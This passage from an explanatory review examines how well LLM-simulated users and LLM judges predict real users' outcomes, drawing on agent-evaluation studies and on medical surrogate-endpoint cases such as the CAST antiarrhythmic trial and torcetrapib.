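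Models also gave overly favorable ratings. On a three-option question about whether the agent seemed human, GPT-5.1's average answer was 1.1 steps higher than people's, though it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. The checking program was much stricter. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people considered 71% successful.

More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Prompting didn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. It was then polite in 28% of messages, down from 44% and closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, up from 7% and further from the 6% for people. Its overall score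 on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Most of the index measures face validity. The part closest to predictive validity is the gap in success rates, which makes up only a sixth of the score and varies much less between most simulators than writing style does. The two can give quite different rankings:

| Who played the customer | Similarity index | Average gap in the agent's success rate, compared with people |
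|---|---|---|
| Other people | 92.7 | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5 | 12.5 points |
| UserLM-8B | 62.0 | 14.0 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 points |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the agent's success rates as well as another group of people did, despite having one of the lowest index scores. A developer who only wanted to know how often the agent would succeed should have preferred it to DeepSeek-V3.1.

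### Do simulators make tasks look easier or harder?

An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulator on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two companies test their agents with different simulators, a difference of several points between the agents' scores may be due entirely to the simulators.

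Seshadri and colleagues then compared simulated customers with real ones. They ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, and chose 18 tasks, three at each possible success rate from 0% to 100%. With real American customers, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in every simulated run, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. The researchers concluded that simulators make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones look too easy.

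This partly conflicts with Zhou and colleagues, who found that most general-purpose simulators make agents look too good. The two studies agree when results are averaged over all 18 tasks, since the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with the simulator and 45.2% with Americans. They disagree about the hardest tasks, where Seshadri's method accounts for at least part of the result. When the simulated success rate is zero, the human rate can't be lower. With only five runs, an agent that really solves a task a fifth of the time with the simulator would still fail every run about a third of the time. Tasks chosen for extreme scores also tend to score closer to the average when measured again, as the highest-scoring drug candidates do.

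Repeating the simulated runs on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the 30.8% is due to chance. Chance was less of a problem for Zhou and colleagues because they defined a task's difficulty by the agent's average success across all their simulators. Chance explains the 39.0% less easily, because the agent averaged about 68% over all retail tasks, so rerunning tasks that had scored 60% would be more likely to raise their scores than to lower them.

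The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the real ones. With real customers, the usual cause was something the customer did (62%, against 40% in simulation), such as misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on how the agent carries out clear requests and might never notice how badly it handles confused ones.

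### Which people does a simulator represent?

The agent and the simulator both performed worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English and Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. Simulated success rates differed from real ones by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second.

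The difference in the agent's success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. Race and dialect overlapped completely in this sample, so the researchers can't tell whether dialect itself caused the difference.

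The researchers also recruited people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. The average absolute gap between simulated and real success was 18.9 points for Indians, 17.6 for Nigerians and 15.6 for Kenyans, compared with 13.0 for Standard American English speakers of the same age. Each group had about forty people, so some of each gap is noise. Random errors make these averages larger because absolute gaps can't cancel out.

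If an agent succeeds more often with one group of users than with another, a simulator that produces one success rate per task can't match both groups. Simple attempts to simulate each group separately have had mixed results. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulator a typical name and a home city, the gap shrank by 7.9 points for Indians, grew by 8.6 for Kenyans and barely changed for Nigerians. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the gap by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Some of these changes in the gap may be due to chance, because the researchers had to sort the tasks by difficulty again after each change to the simulator, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level in the politeness test.

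In *ODYSSIM*, a later project to train simulators on human conversations, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that a simulator that better matches average behaviour may not better match any particular population. The similarity index can't detect this problem, because it compares each simulator with the average of a mostly English-speaking American sample.

### Training against a simulator, then asking people

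Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested predictive validity directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, against different simulators and asked people which copy they preferred.

One simulator was a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on the users' messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. Two LLM judges scored each practice conversation, and the scores served as rewards in reinforcement learning. Only the simulator differed, while the judges, training method and starting assistant stayed the same.

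The researchers then recruited 283 people to work on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each participant saw answers from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better answer each time.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator vs original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
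| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training against the role-playing simulator had produced no improvement that people noticed, but a developer who tested the assistant with that simulator would have seen a large one. The judges' average score for those conversations rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 in the same test, so the developer would also have concluded that the two trained assistants were about equally good.

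The role-playing simulator probably failed because it was too predictable. Its follow-up messages were clear and cooperative, so the assistant got little practice with users who are vague or leave things out. When Suh and colleagues tested assistants with the fine-tuned simulator, scores fell as conversations went on, and faster for an assistant that had trained with a role-playing simulator.

Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant against each simulator, and results can vary between training runs. In other experiments, described below, three runs with identical settings differed by 6.1 points. But the researchers also trained assistants against fine-tuned simulators of two other sizes and against four more role-playing simulators. On WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests judged by other language models, the three assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators beat the original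 assistant in 68% to 75% of comparisons, while the five trained with role-playing simulators beat it in 55% to 63%. WildBench's requests come from WildChat, which may have favoured the fine-tuned simulators, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be luck.

The human study probably overstates the advantage of fine-tuning, because its role-player was the simplest of the five. Starting each conversation with a real user's message raised the WildBench win rate from 55% to 60%, and adding varied personalities raised it to 61%. People never judged the assistants trained with these better role-players.

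Larger role-playing models did not produce clearly better assistants, but the largest fine-tuned simulator produced the best assistant overall. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that general ability doesn't make a model a more realistic user. To benefit from larger models, developers may need to train them on real users' messages.

### Can a less realistic simulator be more useful?

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned their simulator on WildChat users' messages, following the recipe used for an earlier simulator, UserLM-8B. UserLM-8B scored 62.0 on Zhou's similarity index, while Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller relative of Suh's role-playing model, scored 69.5 without such training. A developer choosing by the index would therefore pick the role-playing model over the fine-tuned one, although Suh's results favour fine-tuning.

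This suggests that the more realistic simulator may not always be the more useful one, but it doesn't prove it. Suh and colleagues used neither UserLM-8B nor Qwen2.5-7B as a simulator, and the tasks were very different. WildChat users were pursuing their own aims, whereas a τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed brief. UserLM-8B sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent, and Zhou and colleagues think such specialised models struggle with complex role-playing instructions. In conversations about writing, where nobody calculated the index, Suh's fine-tuned simulator may well have resembled real users more closely than the role-player did. Finally, Zhou and colleagues measured the simulators themselves, whereas Suh and colleagues measured what people thought of the assistants.

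Fine-tuning on human conversations does not always lead to a low index. OSim-8B, the simulator from *ODYSSIM*, was trained on 62 collections of human behaviour and then on specific simulation tasks, and it scored about as well as DeepSeek-V3.1. Its reactions to the agent resembled people's almost as closely as different people's reactions resembled each other. To settle the question, researchers would have to score how closely several simulators resemble people on one set of tasks, train an assistant against each simulator, and have people judge the assistants on the same tasks.

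Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, come closest to this. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that gives simulated customers different manners, such as answering only one question at a time or writing in lower-case shorthand. They kept the versions whose conversations looked most like Zhou's human ones and covered more of their variety. The average similarity on the four behavioural parts of the index rose from 57 to 75 with DeepSeek-V3.1 on airline and retail tasks. Sixteen people who read retail conversations took the new simulated customers for human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for the standard simulator.

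The researchers then trained two copies of an agent on equal numbers of successful conversations. One copy saw only the standard simulator, and the other saw a mixture of standard and more varied simulated customers. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the second agent completed 36.4% of tasks and the first completed 29.5%. The paper's headline improvement of 23% is relative, and the absolute difference is 7 percentage points. People also reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats with the second agent, compared with 18.6% of chats with the first.

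More realistic simulated customers seem to have produced a better agent here, but the evidence is weak. If each agent had about half the chats and every chat were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates would run from about −5 to +19 percentage points. Comparing the agents task by task showed a clearer advantage, with roughly double the odds of success. The participants also weren't quite ordinary customers, because on-screen cards gave them facts during the chat and suggested what to do next.

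A simulator can also be difficult without being useful for training. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, replaced up to 40% of the sentences in a simulated customer's replies with "[inaudible]". Every agent was less successful with these unclear customers. Training with unclear customers instead of clear ones did not improve how agents handled unclear customers by more than the variation between runs. Telling an agent to ask more questions didn't help either, but a new training method did. It has the agent keep a record of what it needs to know and what is still missing. All of these tests used simulated customers, and real customers are rarely unclear in such a mechanical way.

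Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, also tested their agents only with simulators. They trained a user simulator on human conversations, some of which included the users' notes on what they had been thinking, and taught it 13 difficult habits, such as adding requirements late or judging an answer by a standard it had never mentioned. Agents trained with this simulator scored an average of 29.5 across eight kinds of task, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. The advantage held with all nine simulators used for testing, none of which had been used to train the agents.

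Their measurements on τ-bench are further evidence that a simulated user can write like a person without producing the same results as a person. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model, was closer to people in writing style than MIMESIS-9B was (58.7 against 51.8 out of 100). But the agent's success rates with Qwen3-8B differed from its success rates with people by an average of 46.9 points, compared with 6.9 for MIMESIS-9B.

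The second figure may make MIMESIS look more accurate than it is. Phan and colleagues compare their simulators with a 63.6% success rate with real people, which they attribute to an agent running on GPT-5.5, but Zhou and colleagues measured that rate with GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.5 is the better agent, it would presumably succeed more often with real people, and a simulator that keeps its success rate at 63.6% is too difficult. This couldn't plausibly explain the whole difference between 46.9 and 6.9 points, but it makes the claim of near-human accuracy doubtful.

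Suh's experiment gives some idea of how far to trust tests on unfamiliar simulators, because the same assistants were also tested with people. The assistant that people preferred scored highest with every simulator, including one that the researchers had kept out of training, so these tests picked the right winner. They were much less reliable for judging whether training had helped at all. The assistant trained with the role-player scored 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator, which was not used in its training, compared with 60.9 for the original assistant, but people had no preference between the two.

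## Why can a good correlate of the outcome still mislead?

In Suh's experiment, an assistant's scores in simulated conversations rose by 20 points while people noticed no improvement. Cardiologists faced a far more serious version of this problem in the 1980s. Patients with a certain abnormal heart rhythm were more likely to die, and new drugs corrected the rhythm, so many doctors concluded that the drugs would save lives. In a trial of two of the drugs against a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

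### Why doctors trusted the heart rhythm

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers before these have filled with blood. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that patients with more extra beats had a fourfold higher death rate. A causal link was plausible, because an extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that stops the heart from pumping. Hospitals introduced continuous heart monitoring in the late 1960s, and *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes* notes that doctors then treated extra beats for two decades without evidence that this helped. By the 1980s they could prescribe encainide and flecainide, which suppressed extra beats better than older drugs and were easier for patients to tolerate.

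But frequent extra beats might only be a sign of a badly damaged heart, and a drug could then suppress the beats without repairing the damage. Earlier trials had not shown that such drugs prevented sudden deaths. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the trial's sponsor, points out that beta-blockers did lower mortality, but nobody knew whether they did so by suppressing extra beats.

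Commercial interests may have helped to settle the matter early. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of a conference that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and drug companies organised. The conference was meant to decide whether trials of these drugs could count extra beats instead of deaths. Companies supported the cardiologist who led the expert panel, and most speakers favoured counting extra beats, which was cheaper. The FDA accepted this measure, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppressing extra beats didn't guarantee any benefit. Leefmann accepts Holman's account without checking it independently.

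### What happened when researchers counted deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987. All had had a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% could continue. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this phase and 1,727 had qualified to continue. The researchers randomly assigned those 1,727 to either the drug that had reduced their extra beats or a matching placebo.

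Because of this selection, every patient in the comparison had responded to a drug, so poor suppression of extra beats can't explain why the drugs failed. The selection also favoured the drugs, since it excluded anyone who couldn't tolerate them or whose rhythm got worse.

The researchers had planned to test only for a benefit. Before enrolment started, an independent monitoring board asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a warning threshold for harm. In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the groups labelled X and Y. In one group, 3 of 576 patients had died suddenly, compared with 19 of 571 in the other. The board thought these numbers too small to act on and chose not to learn which group was which. By the following April the gap had widened, and the board stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial.

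The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covered 1,455 patients on those two drugs or their placebos, followed for ten months on average. Of the 730 on a drug, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). Total mortality was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about one extra death for every 22 people treated.

The final count covered 1,498 patients. DeMets and Friedman's figures include eight people whom doctors revived after a cardiac arrest:

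| Event | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiac arrest from a rhythm disturbance | 43 | 16 |
| Death or cardiac arrest from another heart problem | 17 | 5 |
| Death from another cause | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs had suppressed one rhythm disturbance and apparently caused deadlier ones, probably because both drugs slow the electrical signal as it crosses the heart. In damaged muscle, a slowed signal can circle back and excite the same tissue again. Patients taking the drugs also died more often from other heart problems, so even a perfect measure of heart rhythm would have missed part of the harm.

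Moricizine had looked slightly beneficial, so the researchers continued with it alone and added a placebo group to the two-week opening phase. DeMets and Friedman report 17 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo during that phase. The original trial could not have detected harm this early because everyone in its opening phase took a drug.

A drug with a different mechanism did no better. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) describes a trial of d-sotalol, which blocks potassium channels instead of sodium channels, in patients similar to those in CAST. The researchers stopped the trial early, after 5.0% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

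### How far does the result extend?

The *Preliminary report* warned that nobody knew whether its findings applied to other patients who might take such drugs. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) argues that cardiologists have applied them far too widely, largely avoiding flecainide for more than thirty years in people with almost any structural heart problem. About 78% of CAST's patients had entered the trial within 30 days of a heart attack, and only about a fifth had a normally strong heartbeat. More than a third had received no treatment to reopen or bypass a blocked artery. Flecainide is probably most dangerous in heart muscle that is short of blood, so the risk may be lower in patients whose disease is stable.

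Some evidence supports this. In one study of people with atrial fibrillation and stable coronary disease, 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% of matched patients on another class of drug. But doctors chose who got which drug, and they may have given flecainide to people who were healthier in ways the matching missed. In another study, patients with obstructed arteries did worse on flecainide-type drugs than on sotalol. Karakasis and colleagues think the evidence justifies new trials but not yet a change in practice.

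### An invented drug

A drug can improve a sign of good health and still kill people. Suppose that 5% of patients die if their extra heartbeats continue and 3% die if the beats stop, and that stopping them causes the lower risk. Without treatment, the beats stop in 20% of patients. A new drug raises that share to 80%, but it also adds 4 percentage points to every patient's risk of death.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
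|---|---|---|
| Patients whose extra beats stop | 20% | 80% |
| Deaths among patients whose beats stop | 3% | 7% |
| Deaths among patients whose beats continue | 5% | 9% |
| Deaths among all patients | 4.6% | 7.4% |

A researcher who knew only how the drug affected extra beats would predict that deaths would fall from 4.6% to 3.4% (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3). They rise to 7.4% instead. The change in deaths has two parts:

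change in deaths = (change in share suppressed × effect of suppression) + drug's other effects

= (0.6 × −2) + 4 = +2.8 points

Suppressing the extra beats can lower the risk of death by at most 1.2 points here, so any other effect that raises the risk by more than that makes the drug harmful. This harm can't be detected from the correlation between extra beats and death, because in both columns patients whose extra beats stop are 2 points less likely to die. A doctor comparing patients on the drug would find that those who responded to it did better.

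A good correlate of the outcome can still mislead because of what statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines it as a situation in which a treatment improves the surrogate on average, and improving the surrogate improves the true outcome on average, but the treatment makes the true outcome worse.

CAST may not be a strict example, because it didn't show whether suppressing extra beats does any good by itself. Suppression may have saved a few lives while the drugs' other effects caused more deaths, or it may have had no effect on survival.

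### Where the causal path breaks

A surrogate works best when the treatment affects the outcome only by changing the surrogate. There are several ways for this to go wrong.

The surrogate and the outcome may share a cause without the surrogate affecting the outcome. For example, a badly scarred heart could produce both extra beats and an early death. Patients also differ in how easily a drug suppresses their extra beats. In CAST and its continuation, those who responded easily had about 40% fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from rhythm disturbances than those who didn't. Doctors may have been right that their responders lived longer, but those patients were at lower risk regardless of the drug.

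A treatment may also affect the outcome through paths that don't involve the surrogate. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives the example of interferon gamma, which greatly reduced serious infections in people with chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder, but didn't change the laboratory markers that researchers had expected it to work through. A company that relied on the markers would have abandoned a useful drug.

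The treatment may also cause harm that the correlate doesn't capture. Ellenberg also describes trials of a hormone treatment for prostate cancer in which high doses shrank tumours and delayed the disease. But patients on a low dose or a placebo lived longer, almost certainly because high doses damaged the heart.

More than one of these can apply to the same drug, and probably did with torcetrapib. People with more HDL, or "good", cholesterol tend to have less heart disease. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL, the harmful kind. People born with a less active form of this protein have more HDL and less heart disease, so the protein looked like an excellent target. But *Unravelling HDL* notes that these people also have less LDL, so the genetic evidence couldn't show that the extra HDL protected them.

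In the main trial, 15,067 patients took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that torcetrapib raised average HDL from 49 to 83 milligrams per decilitre, an increase of 72%. LDL fell by nearly 25% compared with atorvastatin alone. Both changes should have been good for patients, yet those on torcetrapib had a 25% higher rate of cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, and more of them died. The researchers stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median of 550 days.

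*Beyond Body Weight* attributes torcetrapib's harm to side effects unrelated to cholesterol, including higher blood pressure and more aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt balance. Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 2.8 millimetres of mercury in another trial, described in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that this explanation is implausible, because lower LDL should have cut deaths by 25% and higher HDL by 75%, and the side effects would have had to cancel both reductions before causing any net harm.

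That objection holds only if raising HDL protects people. The same article mentions dalcetrapib, a related drug that neither raised blood pressure nor reduced cardiovascular deaths. If HDL is mostly a marker of good health, there was far less benefit for torcetrapib's side effects to cancel. Most likely, HDL was largely off the causal path and torcetrapib also did harm of its own.

A surrogate can mislead even if the treatment has no side effects. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for spotting a dangerous surrogate. Two concern harmful direct effects of the treatment and causes shared by the surrogate and the outcome. The third is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on the surrogate.

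Suppose a drug stops extra heartbeats in 60% of patients, but stopping them raises those patients' risk of death by 1 point. In the other 40%, stopping the beats would cut the risk by 4 points, but the drug doesn't work on them. Stopping the beats in everyone would cut the average risk by 1 point (0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1), and the drug stops them in most patients, yet it raises the average risk by 0.6 points because it works only on the patients who are harmed.

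### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test of whether a surrogate captures everything a treatment does. Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome. The surrogate must tell us something about the outcome, and once we know the surrogate, the treatment must tell us nothing more:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

For suppression to pass the test, patients whose extra beats stop must be equally likely to die with or without the drug. In the invented example, 7% of these patients die with the drug and 3% without it, so suppression fails.

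The criterion states clearly what researchers want from a surrogate, but it is hard to use. Checking it requires a trial that recorded the true outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. A small trial can also fail to find a difference that exists. Even when a surrogate meets the criterion for one drug, the next drug may have a different side effect.

*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that shared causes of the surrogate and the outcome create a further difficulty. Random assignment makes the drug and placebo groups comparable as wholes, but it doesn't make the patients with suppressed beats in each group comparable. In the placebo group, these patients' beats stopped naturally, perhaps because their hearts were healthier. In the drug group, they include many whose beats would otherwise have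 continued. A difference in deaths between these two sets of patients could come from the drug or from the state of their hearts.

If researchers only need to know whether a treatment helps or harms on average, a weaker condition is enough. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) describes one, proposed by Wu and colleagues, that has two requirements. First, in both the treated and untreated groups, the average outcome must never get worse as the surrogate value gets better. Second, at each surrogate value, treated patients must do at least as well on average as untreated ones. The invented drug fails the second requirement, but researchers would again need to count deaths to find out.

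Even a surrogate that correctly predicts a treatment's average effect can fail to reveal harm to individuals. Ma and colleagues constructed a case that satisfies Prentice's criterion and in which treatment raises the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points. But 23.5% of people in that case have a good outcome without the treatment and a bad one with it. Warfarin carries a milder form of this risk, because it prevents strokes in many patients but can cause fatal bleeding in a few.

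### Comparing effects across trials

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and other statisticians developed an approach that doesn't require researchers to work out the causal path. They collect many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the true endpoint, and check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the true endpoint. In its simplest form, they fit a line through the trials:

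effect on true endpoint = a + b × effect on surrogate + error

The R² of this line is the share of the variation in treatments' effects on the outcome that their effects on the surrogate predict. If it is near 1, researchers could predict a similar new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate. The full method also accounts for the error in each trial's estimates of both effects.

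*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this trial-level surrogacy from the association in individual patients. The two can differ greatly in breast cancer. When patients receive drugs before surgery, doctors call it a complete response if the surgeon then finds no remaining tumour. Patients with a complete response relapse or die at less than half the rate of the others. But across 12 trials, a treatment's effect on complete responses barely predicted its effect on relapse and death.

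| Surrogate | True endpoint | Trials (patients) | Trial-level R² | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response, operable breast cancer | Survival without relapse | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 | 0–0.25 |
| Disease-free survival, early HER2-positive breast cancer | Overall survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Survival without progression, advanced colorectal cancer, earlier analysis | Overall survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 | 0.88–1.00 |
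| Survival without progression, advanced colorectal cancer, later analysis | Overall survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 | 0.24–0.68 |

The 0.03 may be partly due to arithmetic. Suppose 40% of patients without a complete response relapse, and 20% of those with one do. If a better drug raises complete responses from 20% to 30%, relapses should fall only from 36% to 34%, even if the surrogate is perfect. So small a change would be hard to detect in most trials. Critics of the analysis also objected that 12 trials were too few, and that the trials compared very different treatments in a mixture of cancer types. These are reasons to doubt that complete response is useless as a surrogate, but they aren't evidence that it works.

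Doctors' reactions to the surrogate can weaken the link further. If a tumour remains after the first drug, they may give the patient stronger treatment after surgery. More patients on the drug with fewer complete responses then get the stronger treatment, and the difference in survival between the drugs may disappear.

The FDA nevertheless accepts complete response as grounds for accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must still show a long-term benefit to obtain full approval. Buyse and colleagues think this policy is hard to justify statistically but defensible clinically. With an R² of 0.03, a drug could easily earn accelerated approval and then fail its confirmatory trial. Much the same had already happened with encainide and flecainide, which the FDA approved for suppressing serious rhythm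 disturbances before CAST showed that they increased deaths.

Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, has done much better. It takes about 6 years for a fifth of patients with early HER2-positive breast cancer to relapse or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die, so using the surrogate could halve the length of a trial. It is also a much less ambitious surrogate, because every death without a relapse counts in both measures. The R² of 0.85 comes from an analysis that left out one outlying trial, so it somewhat overstates how well the surrogate will predict future results. Even at an R² of 0.85, the standard deviation of the true effects around the predictions is about 39% of their overall standard deviation (the square root of 1 − 0.85). At an R² of 0.46, it is 73%.

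Blood pressure is the best-known surrogate to have held up. Patients can't feel any benefit from lowering it, but Ellenberg explains that regulators accept it because trials have amply shown that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes. Makers of new blood pressure drugs therefore don't have to demonstrate that benefit again. Extra heartbeats had also correlated strongly with death, but blood pressure had the additional support of trials in which researchers changed it and then counted what happened to patients. A developer would need the same kind of evidence before letting a judge's score stand in for effects on users.

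Evidence for a surrogate can go out of date. In colorectal cancer, the time until a tumour progressed predicted survival very well (R² = 0.98) when patients had few other treatments to try afterwards. The R² fell to 0.46 in later patients, perhaps because they had more options. A drug with a new mechanism can make any surrogate misleading, including blood pressure, because it may have effects that none of the earlier drugs had. If a drug lowered blood pressure but damaged the heart in some other way, a trial that measured only blood pressure could miss the damage.

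## Does a judge's score predict what a change does to people?

An AI company could test an LLM judge with the kind of evidence that supports blood pressure as a surrogate, and could collect that evidence much faster because it changes its product all the time. It can run an A/B test on each change, randomly assigning users to the old or new version and comparing the outcomes. If the judge also scores both versions, the company can measure each change's effect on the judge's score and on users.

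Companies usually check their judges in other ways. Schultzberg distinguishes four levels of evidence, which for a customer-support agent would answer these questions:

| Level | What the company compares | Question about the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Verdicts on single replies | Do the judge and a human reviewer agree that this reply solves the problem? |
| Cross-system | Rankings of whole systems | Do the judge and people rank several different agents in the same order? |
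| Unit | Score and outcome for the same user in one trial | Once we know the score, does the agent's version tell us anything more about the outcome? |
| Trial | Effects of many separate changes | Do changes that raise the score also solve more customers' problems? |

Only trial-level evidence shows whether a rise in the judge's score is a good reason to release a change. Suppose the judge agrees with expert reviewers about every reply, and two changes each raise the share of correct replies by 3 points. The first fixes the agent's instructions for refunds, and fewer customers have to come back. The second adds all the relevant policies to every reply, so more replies count as correct, but they are so long that customers give up and ask for a human. Although the judge is right about every reply, the company can't use its score to find out which change helped.

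Evidence from comparing whole systems, such as the close match between AlpacaFarm's two rankings, has a different weakness. The systems can differ enormously, and a judge that reliably ranks GPT-4 above a raw language model may not help choose between two wordings of a prompt.

Collecting unit-level evidence means testing Prentice's criterion, which companies can rarely do because the judge typically scores replies to a fixed set of test questions, not the conversations whose outcomes the company records. Schultzberg also proves that meeting the criterion wouldn't be enough. In one counterexample, every change raises the score, and within each trial the score accounts for the whole effect on users. But a higher score helps users in half of the trials and harms them in the other half, so a company can't predict from the gain in score alone whether users will benefit.

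### A judge that is less accurate about the new system

A judge can also get the change in quality itself wrong. Schultzberg describes a judge's accuracy with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of correct replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect replies that it fails. If a share p of the replies is really correct, the judge's pass rate is

pass rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

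In Schultzberg's example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and a new agent raises the share of correct replies from 63% to 65%. The result depends on whether the judge is equally sensitive to both agents' replies.

| | Old agent | New agent, sensitivity still 0.90 | New agent, sensitivity 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that are correct | 63% | 65% | 65% |
| Correct replies passed, as a share of all replies | 56.70% | 58.50% | 56.55% |
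| Incorrect replies passed, as a share of all replies | 1.85% | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| Judge's pass rate | 58.55% | 60.25% | 58.30% |
| Change from the old agent | – | +1.70 points | −0.25 points |

A judge that is equally accurate about both agents measures the true gain of 2 points as 1.7. This does little harm, because the judge shrinks every other change by the same factor (0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85). But if its sensitivity is just three points lower for the new agent's replies, the gain looks like a loss.

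More test questions would make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. With 1,000 questions per agent, the estimated difference is −0.25 points with a 95% margin of about 4.3, so the company would see that the result was inconclusive. With a million questions per agent, the margin falls to about 0.14, and the company would confidently pick the worse agent.

This can happen, for example, because language models tend to favour their own writing. If the old agent runs on the same model as the judge and the new agent doesn't, the judge may be harder on the new agent's replies. If the company knows only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most three points between the agents, an observed change of −0.25 could reflect a true change anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

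The company can correct the error by having people label replies from both agents and estimating the judge's accuracy separately for each. But measuring the difference in sensitivity to within three percentage points would require about 1,350 labeled replies from each agent.

### Ship, test or kill

Suppose the company has solved this problem and has a log of past changes with both kinds of effect. Schultzberg derives a rule for the next change. The company releases the change without an A/B test ("ship") if the judge's score implies at most a 10% chance that it fails to help users. The company drops the change ("kill") if the score implies at most a 10% chance that it helps. Otherwise, it runs an A/B test.

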